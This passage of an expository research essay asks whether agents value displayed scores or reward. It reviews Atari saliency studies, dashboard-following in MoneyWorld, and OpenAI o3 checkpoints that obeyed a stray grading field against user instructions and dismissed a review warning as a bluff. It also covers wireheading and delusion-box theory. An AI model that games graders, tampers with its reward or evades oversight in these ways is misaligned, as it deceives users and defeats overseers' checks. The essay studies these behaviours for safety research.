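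The saliency maps gave almost no indication of these effects. The score stayed about as bright on the maps as in the original game under all four changes, whether or not the agent's play collapsed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. Two other ways of making the maps gave similar results. A map records how much the network's output changes when someone alters part of the image, but not what the network uses that part for or whether the agent can manage without it.

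This problem went well beyond Amidar. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents' behavior, including the claim about score pixels in Breakout. Only three of these claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) found the same sensitivity in Pong, a simple table-tennis game. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they report that a strong agent was "constantly checking the score board", although the computer opponent plays the same way whatever the score. They hid the score and the opponent's side of the screen from a second agent, which learned from recordings of the first while making pessimistic assumptions about what it could not see. The second agent averaged 21.0 points, the maximum, compared with 20.8 for the first. Across 12 Atari games with parts of the screen hidden,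 agents trained this way beat the original agents in seven.

So an agent can play Pong perfectly without seeing the score. But the researchers never hid the score by itself, and the second agent had a different network and training algorithm, so we can't tell from the result how the score alone affected the first agent. Agents can also depend on cues that have nothing to do with points, and this dependence doesn't show that they value those cues. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong agent that reached the maximum score by following the opponent's paddle, a strategy that would fail if the opponent played differently.

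### Reward models that read the score

A reward model is a network that predicts reward, which engineers can use to train a policy when they have no simple rule for computing reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on recordings of expert play in two Atari games. The model had to output 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise, based on the four latest frames.

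In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model relied most on the score display. Any change in the digits meant that the player had just scored, so the model did not need to recognize them. The Breakout model relied on the ball instead. Breakout also displays a score, but it updates one step after the reward, too late to help predict it. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

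Michaud and colleagues also trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps, with and without the display. Some policies learned from the game's true reward and others from a reward model trained with the display visible. The table shows each policy's true return.

| Game | Reward used to train the policy | Score displayed | Score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True reward | 360.3 | 258.5 |
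| Breakout | Reward model | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | True reward | 1,746.0 | 934.0 |
| Seaquest | Reward model | 712.0 | 540.0 |

Even with the true reward, which did not depend on the display, removing the score cut the return by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. In Sonic, hiding the panel had helped. The results are compatible because the Sonic agents faced new levels, whereas the Breakout and Seaquest policies played the games they had trained on, where the score would still work as a marker of their place in the game. But the comparison gives no spread between runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

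The policy trained on the Seaquest reward model lost only 24%, although that model depended heavily on the display. A reward model's output can change greatly without changing which behaviour earns the most, just as doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. Still, Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing methods for learning rewards, since a model given the score may learn nothing else about the game.

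A reward model makes no choices, so it makes little sense to ask whether it wants a high score. It was trained to predict points, and reading the displayed score is a sensible way to do that. But a policy trained on its predictions could learn to tamper with the display. Suppose the warehouse program counted deliveries by watching the wall screen instead of using the sensor. Typing a higher number on the keypad would then produce real reward, and training would reinforce the typing even in a robot that had never cared about the number. This weakness is harmless in Seaquest because the player can change the score only by earning points.

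### Giving up points for a higher number

None of these experiments shows that an agent wanted a high displayed score. An experiment could show this only if the agent gave up real points to raise the displayed score, as in the warehouse keypad test. In Amidar, experimenters could add a square that adds 100 to the displayed score but earns no reward, and place it far enough from the normal route that the agent would lose points by visiting it. None of the studies gave its agent a choice like this. The researchers changed, covered or removed the display and then measured how well the agent played.

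Such a game would be easy to build. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) already tests trained agents on modified Atari games without further training. As with the keypad, it is harder to make sure the agent knows what the square does. If it learns this by visiting the square during training, it also learns that the visit earns no points, and the habit will probably fade. If the square gives real points in training and stops giving them only in the test, the agent may keep visiting it out of habit. A model-free agent that has never visited the square cannot predict that a visit will raise the number.

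A simpler first step would be to look at the value estimate V that many of these agents compute. Experimenters could change only the digits and record whether V rises or falls. Existing saliency maps cannot answer this, because the version for V squares the difference:

S_V = ½ |V(I) − V(I′)|²

The result is the same whether the agent expects more reward or less. Blurring a score also makes it harder to read without raising it. If V did rise with the score, a planning agent that relied on V might well go out of its way to increase the score. For a purely reactive agent, a higher V could mean only that high scores had usually accompanied good play. A better test would use an agent that can understand, before it chooses, that the score on the screen no longer matches the reward.

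## Displayed scores in language models

A language model can read in its prompt what score each action will earn and use this information before trying any of them. Researchers can therefore offer it a choice between a task and a displayed score, which the Atari experiments lacked. Training encourages a model to read such a display only if it provides information the model could not learn otherwise.

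### What a display is worth

Suppose a policy chooses one of four actions each day. The honest action does the task properly and always earns a reward of 5. The other three are flashy but do nothing for the task. Each day one of them, chosen at random, earns 12 and the other two earn 0. If the policy can't tell which one earns 12, picking a flashy action earns 12/3 = 4 on average, so it does best by taking the honest action.

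If a display shows each morning which flashy action will be rewarded, a policy that reads it can earn 12 every day instead of 5, so the display is worth 7. If the same flashy action were rewarded every day, the policy would find it by trial and error and earn 12 even without the display, so the display would be worth nothing. The table adds two cases in between.

| Which flashy action pays | Best average reward without the display | Best average reward with it | Worth of the display |
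|---|---|---|---|
| A random one each day | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| The same one on three days in four | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| The same one every day | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A random one each day, but the display is right only half the time | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the general definition. Let V\* be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve. An observation X is "material" if taking it away lowers that maximum:

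V\*(without X) < V\*(with X)

The definition applies to a single decision and to observations that the decision does not affect. It therefore fits a notice shown before the choice better than a running total, which the policy's own actions change.

Everitt and colleagues also define a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable. If the rewarded action is random, every optimal policy follows the display. If the rewarded action is always the same, a policy that ignores the display does as well as one that follows it, so the reward doesn't favor either during training. A worthless display may therefore still influence the policy, as the level-specific features did in the proof by Song and colleagues.

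We can also work out how fast training would teach a policy to use the display. For a softmax policy, the average update to an action's score before the softmax is proportional to

π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's current average. A policy that picks all four actions equally often averages 4.25. The advertised action beats this by 7.75 and the honest action beats it by only 0.75, so the push towards the advertised action is about ten times as strong.

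A language model may well start out honest. If it takes the honest action 97% of the time and each flashy action 1% of the time, the push towards the advertised action is nearly 30 times weaker than before, because the model rarely tries it. But that push is still more than twice the push towards the honest action, so the model still learns the advertised action, only more slowly.

This calculation explains why a policy would read the display, but not why it would value a high number on it. An arrow pointing at the rewarded action, like the hint pixels in the Atari experiments, would also be worth 7.

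### Following the dashboard in MoneyWorld

Companies increasingly deploy agents that can see a balance, a score or a dashboard of business targets while they work. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied what reinforcement learning does to a policy that can see such a display, in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld. The trained policy pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the true task, even in domains held out of training, while policies that had never seen the display stayed honest. When the researchers rewrote the display, the trained policy followed the payoff to its new place.

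The training also affected how models behaved when safety was at stake. One model had trained only on harmless tasks about money, with no safety content. It always took the safe action when no dashboard was in view, but switched to an unsafe one whenever a dashboard rewarded it. Once the researchers hid the dashboard, the model went back to the safe action. They found the same effect in models of different sizes and families.

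These results go well beyond the Atari evidence. Changing the digits in Amidar mostly made the agent play badly, whereas rewriting the dashboard made the MoneyWorld policy pursue a new target. The policy therefore cannot simply have memorised which actions earn a payoff. It also gave up the task for the displayed payoff, so by the behavioural definition it valued that payoff more than the task, at least in the kinds of situation Che and Wu tested.

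It is less clear whether the policy valued the displayed number or the reward that the number led it to expect. Che and Wu write that greed is learned "when following such a channel pays", as we would expect from the calculation above. But if the display predicted reward well in training, a policy that values reward would follow it as closely as one that values a high number or one that has learned to treat the dashboard as a set of instructions. All three would follow a rewritten dashboard, and would lose their reason for the unsafe action once they could no longer see the dashboard.

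To separate the two possibilities, researchers could convince the model that the dashboard is broken and that a separate grader will reward the honest action. The model should then be honest if it values reward, but keep following the dashboard if it values the displayed score. Researchers could also offer the equivalent of the warehouse keypad, an action that raises the displayed balance but that the model predicts will earn no reward.

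Che and Wu call the behaviour "reward-channel addiction". Like someone addicted to a drug, the policy gives up other things for the payoff, but a person with an addiction usually also seeks out the drug when it is absent. Researchers could test whether the model does this by hiding the dashboard and letting the model give up some task performance to open it. The model might open it just for the information, since in the four-action example seeing the display is worth up to 7. Opening it after the last decision, when the information could no longer help, would be stronger evidence of addiction.

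Whatever explains the policy's behaviour, it creates a problem for safety testing, because tests without a dashboard would have shown the model always taking the safe action. Hiding the dashboard from deployed agents might be a useful safeguard, but developers who intend to show one should test the model with it, including in cases where an unsafe action would raise the displayed score.

### A grading note in the prompt

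The MoneyWorld researchers tested whether training could make a policy follow a display. A much simpler test examined whether a similar tendency had developed in OpenAI's o3, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, during training meant to improve its general abilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that this training came before any training for safety or alignment. The test used checkpoints, which are copies of the model that OpenAI saved at different stages.

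During this stage, the share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model often recognised an alignment test, reasoned about it at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. In nearly every scenario it seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward, though the researchers had at first thought it was trying to work out whether the scenario was real.

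*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes almost all of the scenario. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a stray field indicating that an odd number, which violates the instruction, will be rewarded. The "gaming rate" is the share of answers in which the model gives an odd number. Changing the wording of the instruction had a large effect on this rate, but it was consistently higher for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

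*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example with the numbers reversed. A user wanted a random odd number, but metadata in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, so the behaviour isn't just a preference for odd numbers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, notes that the researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

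The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model followed it only because it was conspicuous in a prompt that otherwise contained a single instruction. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the field under related names such as "score" and "grade", but not under "cost" or "loss", so it was not doing whatever a conspicuous field mentioned.

However, the renaming is weaker evidence about motive. If odd numbers have a cost, avoiding the cost and obeying the instruction lead to the same answer, so any model that understands the word "cost" should give it. The model also ignored the field when its name was "evaluation", which is harder to explain. *A Toy Environment* groups this name with the negative ones, but an evaluation can be good or bad, and we might have expected a model looking for any clue about grading to use it.

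The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language that uses only a few punctuation marks. By the end of this stage of training, the model could decode the hint by reasoning alone, and it then followed the hint. An automatic reaction to the word "reward" cannot explain this, because the word does not appear in readable form. But a passage in code also looks like a puzzle that someone wants solved, so the model's effort is not clear evidence that it cared about the reward.

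The model's reasoning in other tests fits the idea that it was tracking how its answers would be graded, whatever the grading was called. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. It also increasingly used words such as "scoreboard" and "watchers" for feedback and oversight that were not part of the story in the prompt.

We can only guess how training produced this habit, but the calculation with four actions suggests one possibility. Instructions often don't specify a detail that the grader checks, such as the exact format of an answer. A model that can work out what the grader wants checked will then get more reward than one that guesses, so training would reward attention to grading even without any cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in o3's training environments over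 this period.

### Whether the model is just confused

The late checkpoint may sincerely want to do what the user asks, but wrongly conclude from the field that the user would like an odd number. This explanation can look right in any single transcript, because the prompt contains conflicting information and the model tends to consider almost every plausible interpretation several times.

If this were the full explanation, clearer instructions should solve the problem. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and then that they did not want it to do so, in increasingly emphatic and specific terms. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. A model that misreads a small share of prompts would also have a gaming rate above zero, so this result isn't decisive. The comparison between checkpoints is more informative. More training should generally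 make a model better at understanding a plain instruction, yet this model became more likely to go against one.

Tests that threatened the model with being caught give better evidence. The researchers added a line to the prompt stating that a certain percentage of responses "must be checked for compliance with user instructions". The model gamed the test somewhat less, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. The researchers then warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the user's instructions. The late checkpoint still did not stop gaming the test completely. In its reasoning, it often dismissed the warning as a bluff, writing in one passage that the warning was there "to scare but there is no actual human review".

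In at least some cases, the model seems to have understood that it was going against the instruction. If it had believed the user wanted an odd number, it would have had no need to persuade itself that nobody would check whether it had obeyed. But its reasoning was long and contradictory, so we can't be sure that the passage about a bluff determined the answer.

A subtler misreading is harder to rule out. The model may have learned from its training tasks that the grading rule is the real request and that the rest of the prompt only approximately describes it. It sometimes concluded that the developers intended it to follow the hint, or that they wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model like this has a settled but mistaken view about whose wishes count, so it isn't confused in the ordinary sense. It gives the user the wrong number, as a model that wants reward would, and the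 two would be very hard to tell apart by their behaviour.

Participants in the discussion below *A Toy Environment* debated whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One said of the model that "we can't tell what it is", in answer to a common reaction to the late checkpoint's reasoning, that the model merely sought reward within the current episode and was therefore less worrying. Another objected that only a model close to that description would take such obvious bait, because a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that the model often decided that nobody would catch it or that the hack was allowed, so it may not have thought it was revealing anything. It might also reason, probably correctly, that developers would not respond to a misstep in a toy test with the kind of expensive retraining that could remove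 a deeper goal. This reply seems convincing, because the test shows what the model follows but little about why.

### After safety training

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes an exchange confirming that o3 had safety training in between. This training may have removed the tendency to follow the grader, or it may have taught the model to recognise tests like this one. One participant, who favoured the first explanation, argued that OpenAI had probably not trained o3 on prompts with a stray grading field, so the improvement must have carried over from other situations. Another replied that when the released model declined the hint, it wrote explicitly and at length about being in an alignment test. Nobody had yet checked whether those thoughts were the reason it declined.

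The same training had different results on two other tests in the post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. One test puts the model under pressure to falsify a log of measurements. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of responses with reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the other test, the model has an impossible programming task and can falsely report that it is finished. The share of responses with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large fall in the first test could mean that the model stopped thinking about the grader, or only that it stopped writing about it.

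Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt may also become less useful as models improve. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was markedly more likely than the o3 checkpoints to recognise such a prompt as a test and then go against the stated grader, but only when the preference appeared in the user's message. In another transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that. A model that obeys the user can therefore still be following a grader, one it has inferred. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders through further training instead of the prompt.

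## Running totals and future return

The displays in MoneyWorld and the o3 tests showed a model what its next action would earn, whereas a running total shows an agent what it has already earned. An agent that only wants as much reward as possible should not care about this total for its own sake, because it can't change what it has already earned.

### Why past reward drops out

Suppose an agent has earned C points so far and will earn a further G, which is still uncertain. The expected total under a given plan is

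E[C + G | plan] = C + E[G | plan]

The running total C is the same for every plan, so only the expected future reward affects which plan is best. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about standard reinforcement learning, then discusses goals for which the point does not hold.

The total can still help an agent predict future reward. A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21, and the Sonic agent could use its score panel as a clock. If the agent can already see everything else that matters, it loses nothing when the total is hidden.

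### An agent that needs ten points

Suppose the agent has one choice left, between a sure 2 points and a 50% chance of 5. The gamble is worth 2.5 points on average, so an agent that maximises expected points takes it however many points it already has.

Another agent needs at least 10 points by the end and gains nothing from extra points. At a total of 8, it takes the sure 2 points because they guarantee success. At a total of 5, it gambles because the sure points would only bring it to 7. If it can't see its total, which is equally likely to be 5 or 8, it succeeds half the time whichever option it chooses. Seeing the total raises its success rate to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. The maximiser gains nothing from seeing its total.

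With several choices left, we can work backwards. Let Vₙ(y) be the best chance of success with n choices left and a total of y. V₀(y) is 1 if y is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and

Vₙ(y) = maxₐ E[Vₙ₋₁(y + rₐ)]

where rₐ is the reward from option a. At a total of 6 with one choice left, the agent has to gamble. With two choices left, it can take the sure points twice and be certain of reaching 10, whereas gambling first would succeed only 75% of the time.

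Adding the total to the state is an example of state augmentation. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) trace the idea to work by David Kreps in 1977. They prove that for a wide range of attitudes to risk, the best policy needs only the current state and the total so far. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) applies the same method to targets like the one above.

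*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) had used a similar method to minimize the average cost in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. Its extra variable, s, is the threshold beyond which further costs matter. After a cost c, s becomes (s − c)/β, where β is the discount factor. Without discounting, s is the remaining budget.

An agent can be averse to risk and still ignore its running total. Suppose it values a final total y at −e^(−y/2), so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. Points already earned multiply the value of every option by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent takes the sure 2 points at any total. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a proof that, without discounting, only linear and exponential utilities allow an agent to ignore the total.

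In Bäuerle and Rieder's casino example, the best bet depends on the gambler's running total even though there is no target to reach. A gambler who values final capital by its square root, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6, should always bet 5/13 of their current capital. That is about 38 with a capital of 100 and 385 with a capital of 1,000.

### A Pong agent with adjustable targets

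Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent whose goal requires it to use a running total. They call this total the "stock", and the designer sets its starting value. Suppose each apple earns 1 point and the agent tries to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. It collects three apples if the stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

They trained an agent of this kind on Pong, with +1 for each point it won and −1 for each point it lost, and gave the stock to the network as an extra input. They could then set different target returns for the same trained agent over a 25-second game by changing only the starting stock. With discounting, it averaged −2.06 when the target was −2, and 0.88 when the target was 1. To hit a negative target, it had to let its opponent score. It reached only 2.26 when the target was 4, probably because too little of its training data came close to a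 return that high.

Unlike the altered scores in Amidar, a new starting stock made the agent play competently towards a different result. During training, the researchers had relabelled its recorded games with many different starting totals, and they could not reproduce the result without this step. However, the experiment does not show whether the agent valued the number or treated it as a record of points, because changing the starting stock in this design is equivalent to changing the target.

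### Wanting a high total and wanting future return

In many games, each reward equals the change in a counter. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a DQN agent whose reward could be the difference between the scores displayed in two successive images. If the counter goes from C₀ to C_T over T steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to C_T − C₀. As with the warehouse screen, the plan with the highest expected return also has the highest expected final total.

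Discounting breaks this agreement. Suppose an agent can have 10 points now or 10.5 at the next step, and γ = 0.9. The later reward is worth 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45, so an agent that values return takes the 10 points now. An agent that wants a high final total waits. Rearranging the discounted sum shows where the difference comes from:

G = γᵀ⁻¹C_T + (1 − γ)(C₁ + γC₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²C_T₋₁) − C₀

An agent that maximises discounted return therefore acts as if it cared how high the counter is at every step, not only at the end.

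The two goals also lead to different choices when the agent can raise the counter without earning reward, as with the warehouse keypad. Suppose an agent has earned 5 points and has one choice left, with the same two options as before. An experimenter changes the total on the screen from 5 to 8, either secretly or in full view of the agent. In a separate trial, the screen still shows 5, but the agent can use its last choice to press a keypad that adds 10 to the displayed total and earns nothing. The table shows what agents with different goals would do if they understood the situation.

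| What the agent wants | Secret change to 8 | Open change to 8 | Keypad available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest possible number on the screen | Gambles | Gambles | Presses it |
| At least 10 on the screen | Takes the sure 2 | Takes the sure 2 | Presses it |
| At least 10 points earned | Takes the sure 2 | Gambles | Gambles |
| As much future reward as possible | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

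An agent that wants to have earned 10 points treats the displayed score as evidence of what it has earned, so it responds to an altered score only if it doesn't know about the alteration. An agent that wants future reward ignores the displayed score. An agent that wants the displayed score to be as high as possible also ignores it until it gets a chance to raise it, because the current total is already fixed, as past reward is for a reward maximiser. Changing the digits in Amidar therefore could not reveal whether the agent wanted a high score.

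### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, in his "reward hypothesis", that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is a claim about how to state goals, not about what training produces.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarises the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. A person's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, roughly that delaying an outcome by one step scales its importance by a discount factor. The first axiom, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so someone who thinks justice and happiness cannot be compared would reject it. Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk.

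A "Markov" reward, which depends only on the current situation, has further limits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 result showing that, for some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one.

For example, suppose our robot passes two crossings on each trip and should keep left at both or right at both so that people can predict its route. Let the rewards be a_L and a_R for going left or right at the first crossing, and b_L and b_R at the second. The acceptable policies earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R. The unacceptable ones earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

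Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state at the second crossing includes the robot's first choice, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a match. The ten-point goal works similarly: once the total is in the state, the designer can give 1 when it first reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general recipe. If f(C) is the value of finishing with a total of C and there is no discounting, the reward for each step should be

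f(Cₜ₊₁) − f(Cₜ)

For an agent that should collect exactly three apples, the new reward is +1 for each of the first three and −1 for each one after that. An agent that maximises this reward stops at three, so if we count apples instead of reward, it behaves like a target-seeker. When we say that an agent ignores its past reward, we therefore have to specify which reward we mean.

Some goals cannot be expressed as rewards even when the state includes the running total. Suppose any chance of finishing below zero is unacceptable, and a small chance is as bad as a large one. Let a coin flip decide between an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one. The mixture's expected sum of rewards is halfway between those of the two policies, but under this goal the mixture is no better than the unacceptable policy. Ávila Pires and colleagues' method can find the best policy for this goal in undiscounted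 tasks of limited length, because it tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of the average.

These results show that the reward hypothesis is less general than it sounds, but reward can still be useful for stating goals. Abel and colleagues recommend recognising what a reward function assumes and being open to other ways of describing goals. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is more critical, describing the hypothesis as a barrier to progress on some complex problems and proposing explicit goals and constraints instead.

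### A reward with a cap

One alternative to an open-ended total is a "homeostatic" reward, which an agent earns by reducing a need, much as eating reduces hunger. This is the recipe above, with f falling as the agent's needs move away from their ideal level. Such a reward has a limit, so we might expect an agent to gain little by exploiting it. Metoyer tested this expectation in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026).

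In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Metoyer gave it three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew at every step until the agent relieved it or it reached 1. The agent could observe all three. Their combined "drive" was the sum of their squares, which started at 0.75:

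D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step the agent received the reduction in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, as a reward. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can get at most 0.75 from them in an episode. Metoyer proved that the same limit holds with discounting. The agent earned a separate task reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and this reward was larger if it got there quickly. In some runs, the agent could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero.

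PPO learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

Agents could earn more reward by solving the task than by giving it up. An episode that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however often the agent uses the reset. Metoyer searched for good routes on 200 sampled layouts of each task and found that, in the settings with a reset action, an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every layout by solving the task and resetting once or twice along the way. The DoorKey agents trained with the reset earned only about 0.7. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it.

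The agents satisfied the homeostatic reward without solving the task. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward. Late in training, they had opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

However, this is weak evidence that the agents wanted their needs to be low, because their choices were close to random. In the two settings where needs grew slowly, they used the reset on about 6% and 10% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Where needs grew faster, they used it on 19–27% of steps, so their behaviour responded to the needs to some extent. Metoyer concludes only that PPO failed to learn the task. One possible reason is that a nearly random agent already collects most of the capped reward, and these frequent rewards make it hard to learn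 from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this.

Some agents without a reset action made a different mistake. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many of them kept dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up earned a reward, but the need to pick things up had to grow first, and that growth lost as much reward as the pick-up gained. The agents' other two needs stayed near their maximum. With the fastest growth, these agents had a homeostatic return between −1.27 and −1.54. They repeatedly earned small immediate rewards instead of a higher return, though this could be a failure of learning and not a preference for immediate reward. In KeyCorridor, almost every agent stopped making repeated pick-ups by the end of training. One of 80 still averaged about five per episode, but it solved the task.

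Metoyer also tried penalizing the reset in one DoorKey setting. PPO solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, in 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted about three successes with the 0.1 penalty. With no homeostatic reward, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, so in this setting it did worse with a need it could reset without penalty than with no need.

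## Agents whose utility depends on what they observe

Metoyer's experiments don't show whether the agents wanted the wrong thing or just learned badly. Theorists avoid this ambiguity by studying ideal agents, which by definition always choose the best action according to a stated goal. They then ask what an agent with that goal would do, especially once it can change what it observes.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI rules out the programs that contradict its history, uses the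 rest to predict where each course of action would lead, and chooses the course with the highest expected sum of rewards. No computer can do the full calculation, but researchers can prove theorems about AIXI and approximate it in small environments.

AIXI is a reward-maximizer by definition. Turner's argument about what reward strengthens doesn't apply to it, because no training algorithm adjusts its behaviour. To work like AIXI, our warehouse robot would need an input from the wire. It would then use the battery to send itself +1s whenever that was quicker than delivering parcels.

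### Dewey's three agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compared reward maximisers with two alternatives. Let h be a complete history of actions, observations and any rewards up to a final step m, and let P(h | π) be the probability that the agent assigns to this history if it follows plan π. In simplified notation, a reward maximiser such as AIXI chooses the plan with the highest value of

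Σₕ P(h | π) (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

An observation-utility agent has a utility function U of its own, which gives every history a score. It maximises

Σₕ P(h | π) U(h)

A value learner is unsure which utility function is right. It gives each candidate a probability that depends on the history, and maximises

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Suppose the robot is an observation-utility agent whose U gives 1 for each parcel it sees reach the bay. It can deliver 30 more parcels this shift. Or it could replace U with a function that gives 1,000 for standing still, and then stand still. The robot compares these plans before it changes anything, so it uses its present U, which scores the first plan 30 and the second 0. It has no reason to rewrite U, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for rewriting it. A reward maximiser that could edit the program that computes its reward would do so, because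 it would expect 1,000 from editing and 30 from working.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proved a more general version of this result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. If another course of action scored higher under the present U, the agent would already be planning to take it and would not need a new U. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Without this assumption, a visitor might offer to deliver 50 parcels if the robot rewrote its U, and accepting would score higher under the present U.

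Keeping U is useful only if U measures the right thing. If U adds up the rewards in the history, Dewey's second formula becomes the same as the first. An agent with this U would refuse to replace U but would still touch the battery to the wire.

A value learner has a reason to find out what people want. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver your sandwich to either your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to your wanting it at home. Flying there directly has an expected utility of 0.6. If calling you first to ask lowers utility by 0.05, the expected utility of calling is 0.95, so the drone calls.

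However, this depends on the rule that sets P(U | h). If the rule accepted any text message as proof, the drone could send itself a message asking for the sandwich to be delivered to the nearest roof. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent would steer their own learning this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent that would not.

### The delusion box

An observation-utility agent might keep its utility function U but feed it false observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled this with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent also chooses a program d for the box, and it receives d(o) instead of the true observation o. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. For the robot, the box would be like a small screen it could hold in front of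 its camera and fill with any picture.

They considered four agents that predict and plan much as AIXI does but get utility from different things.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations quickly |
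| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent's choice depends on the probability p that the box exists. The largest possible reward is 1, so a plan to use the box is worth at least p per step. Suppose the agent would otherwise average a reward of r̄ in a world with a box. In a world without one, it could get at most 1. A plan that ignores the box is therefore worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), and the agent uses the box once

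p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty to use the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the box can show it the right observations in 3 steps, but actually reaching the goal takes 10. Using the box then has an expected utility of p/8 and doing the task has a utility of 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if p is greater than 1/128.

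The reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can no longer see the world. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, since it learns nothing new about the world from images it made itself.

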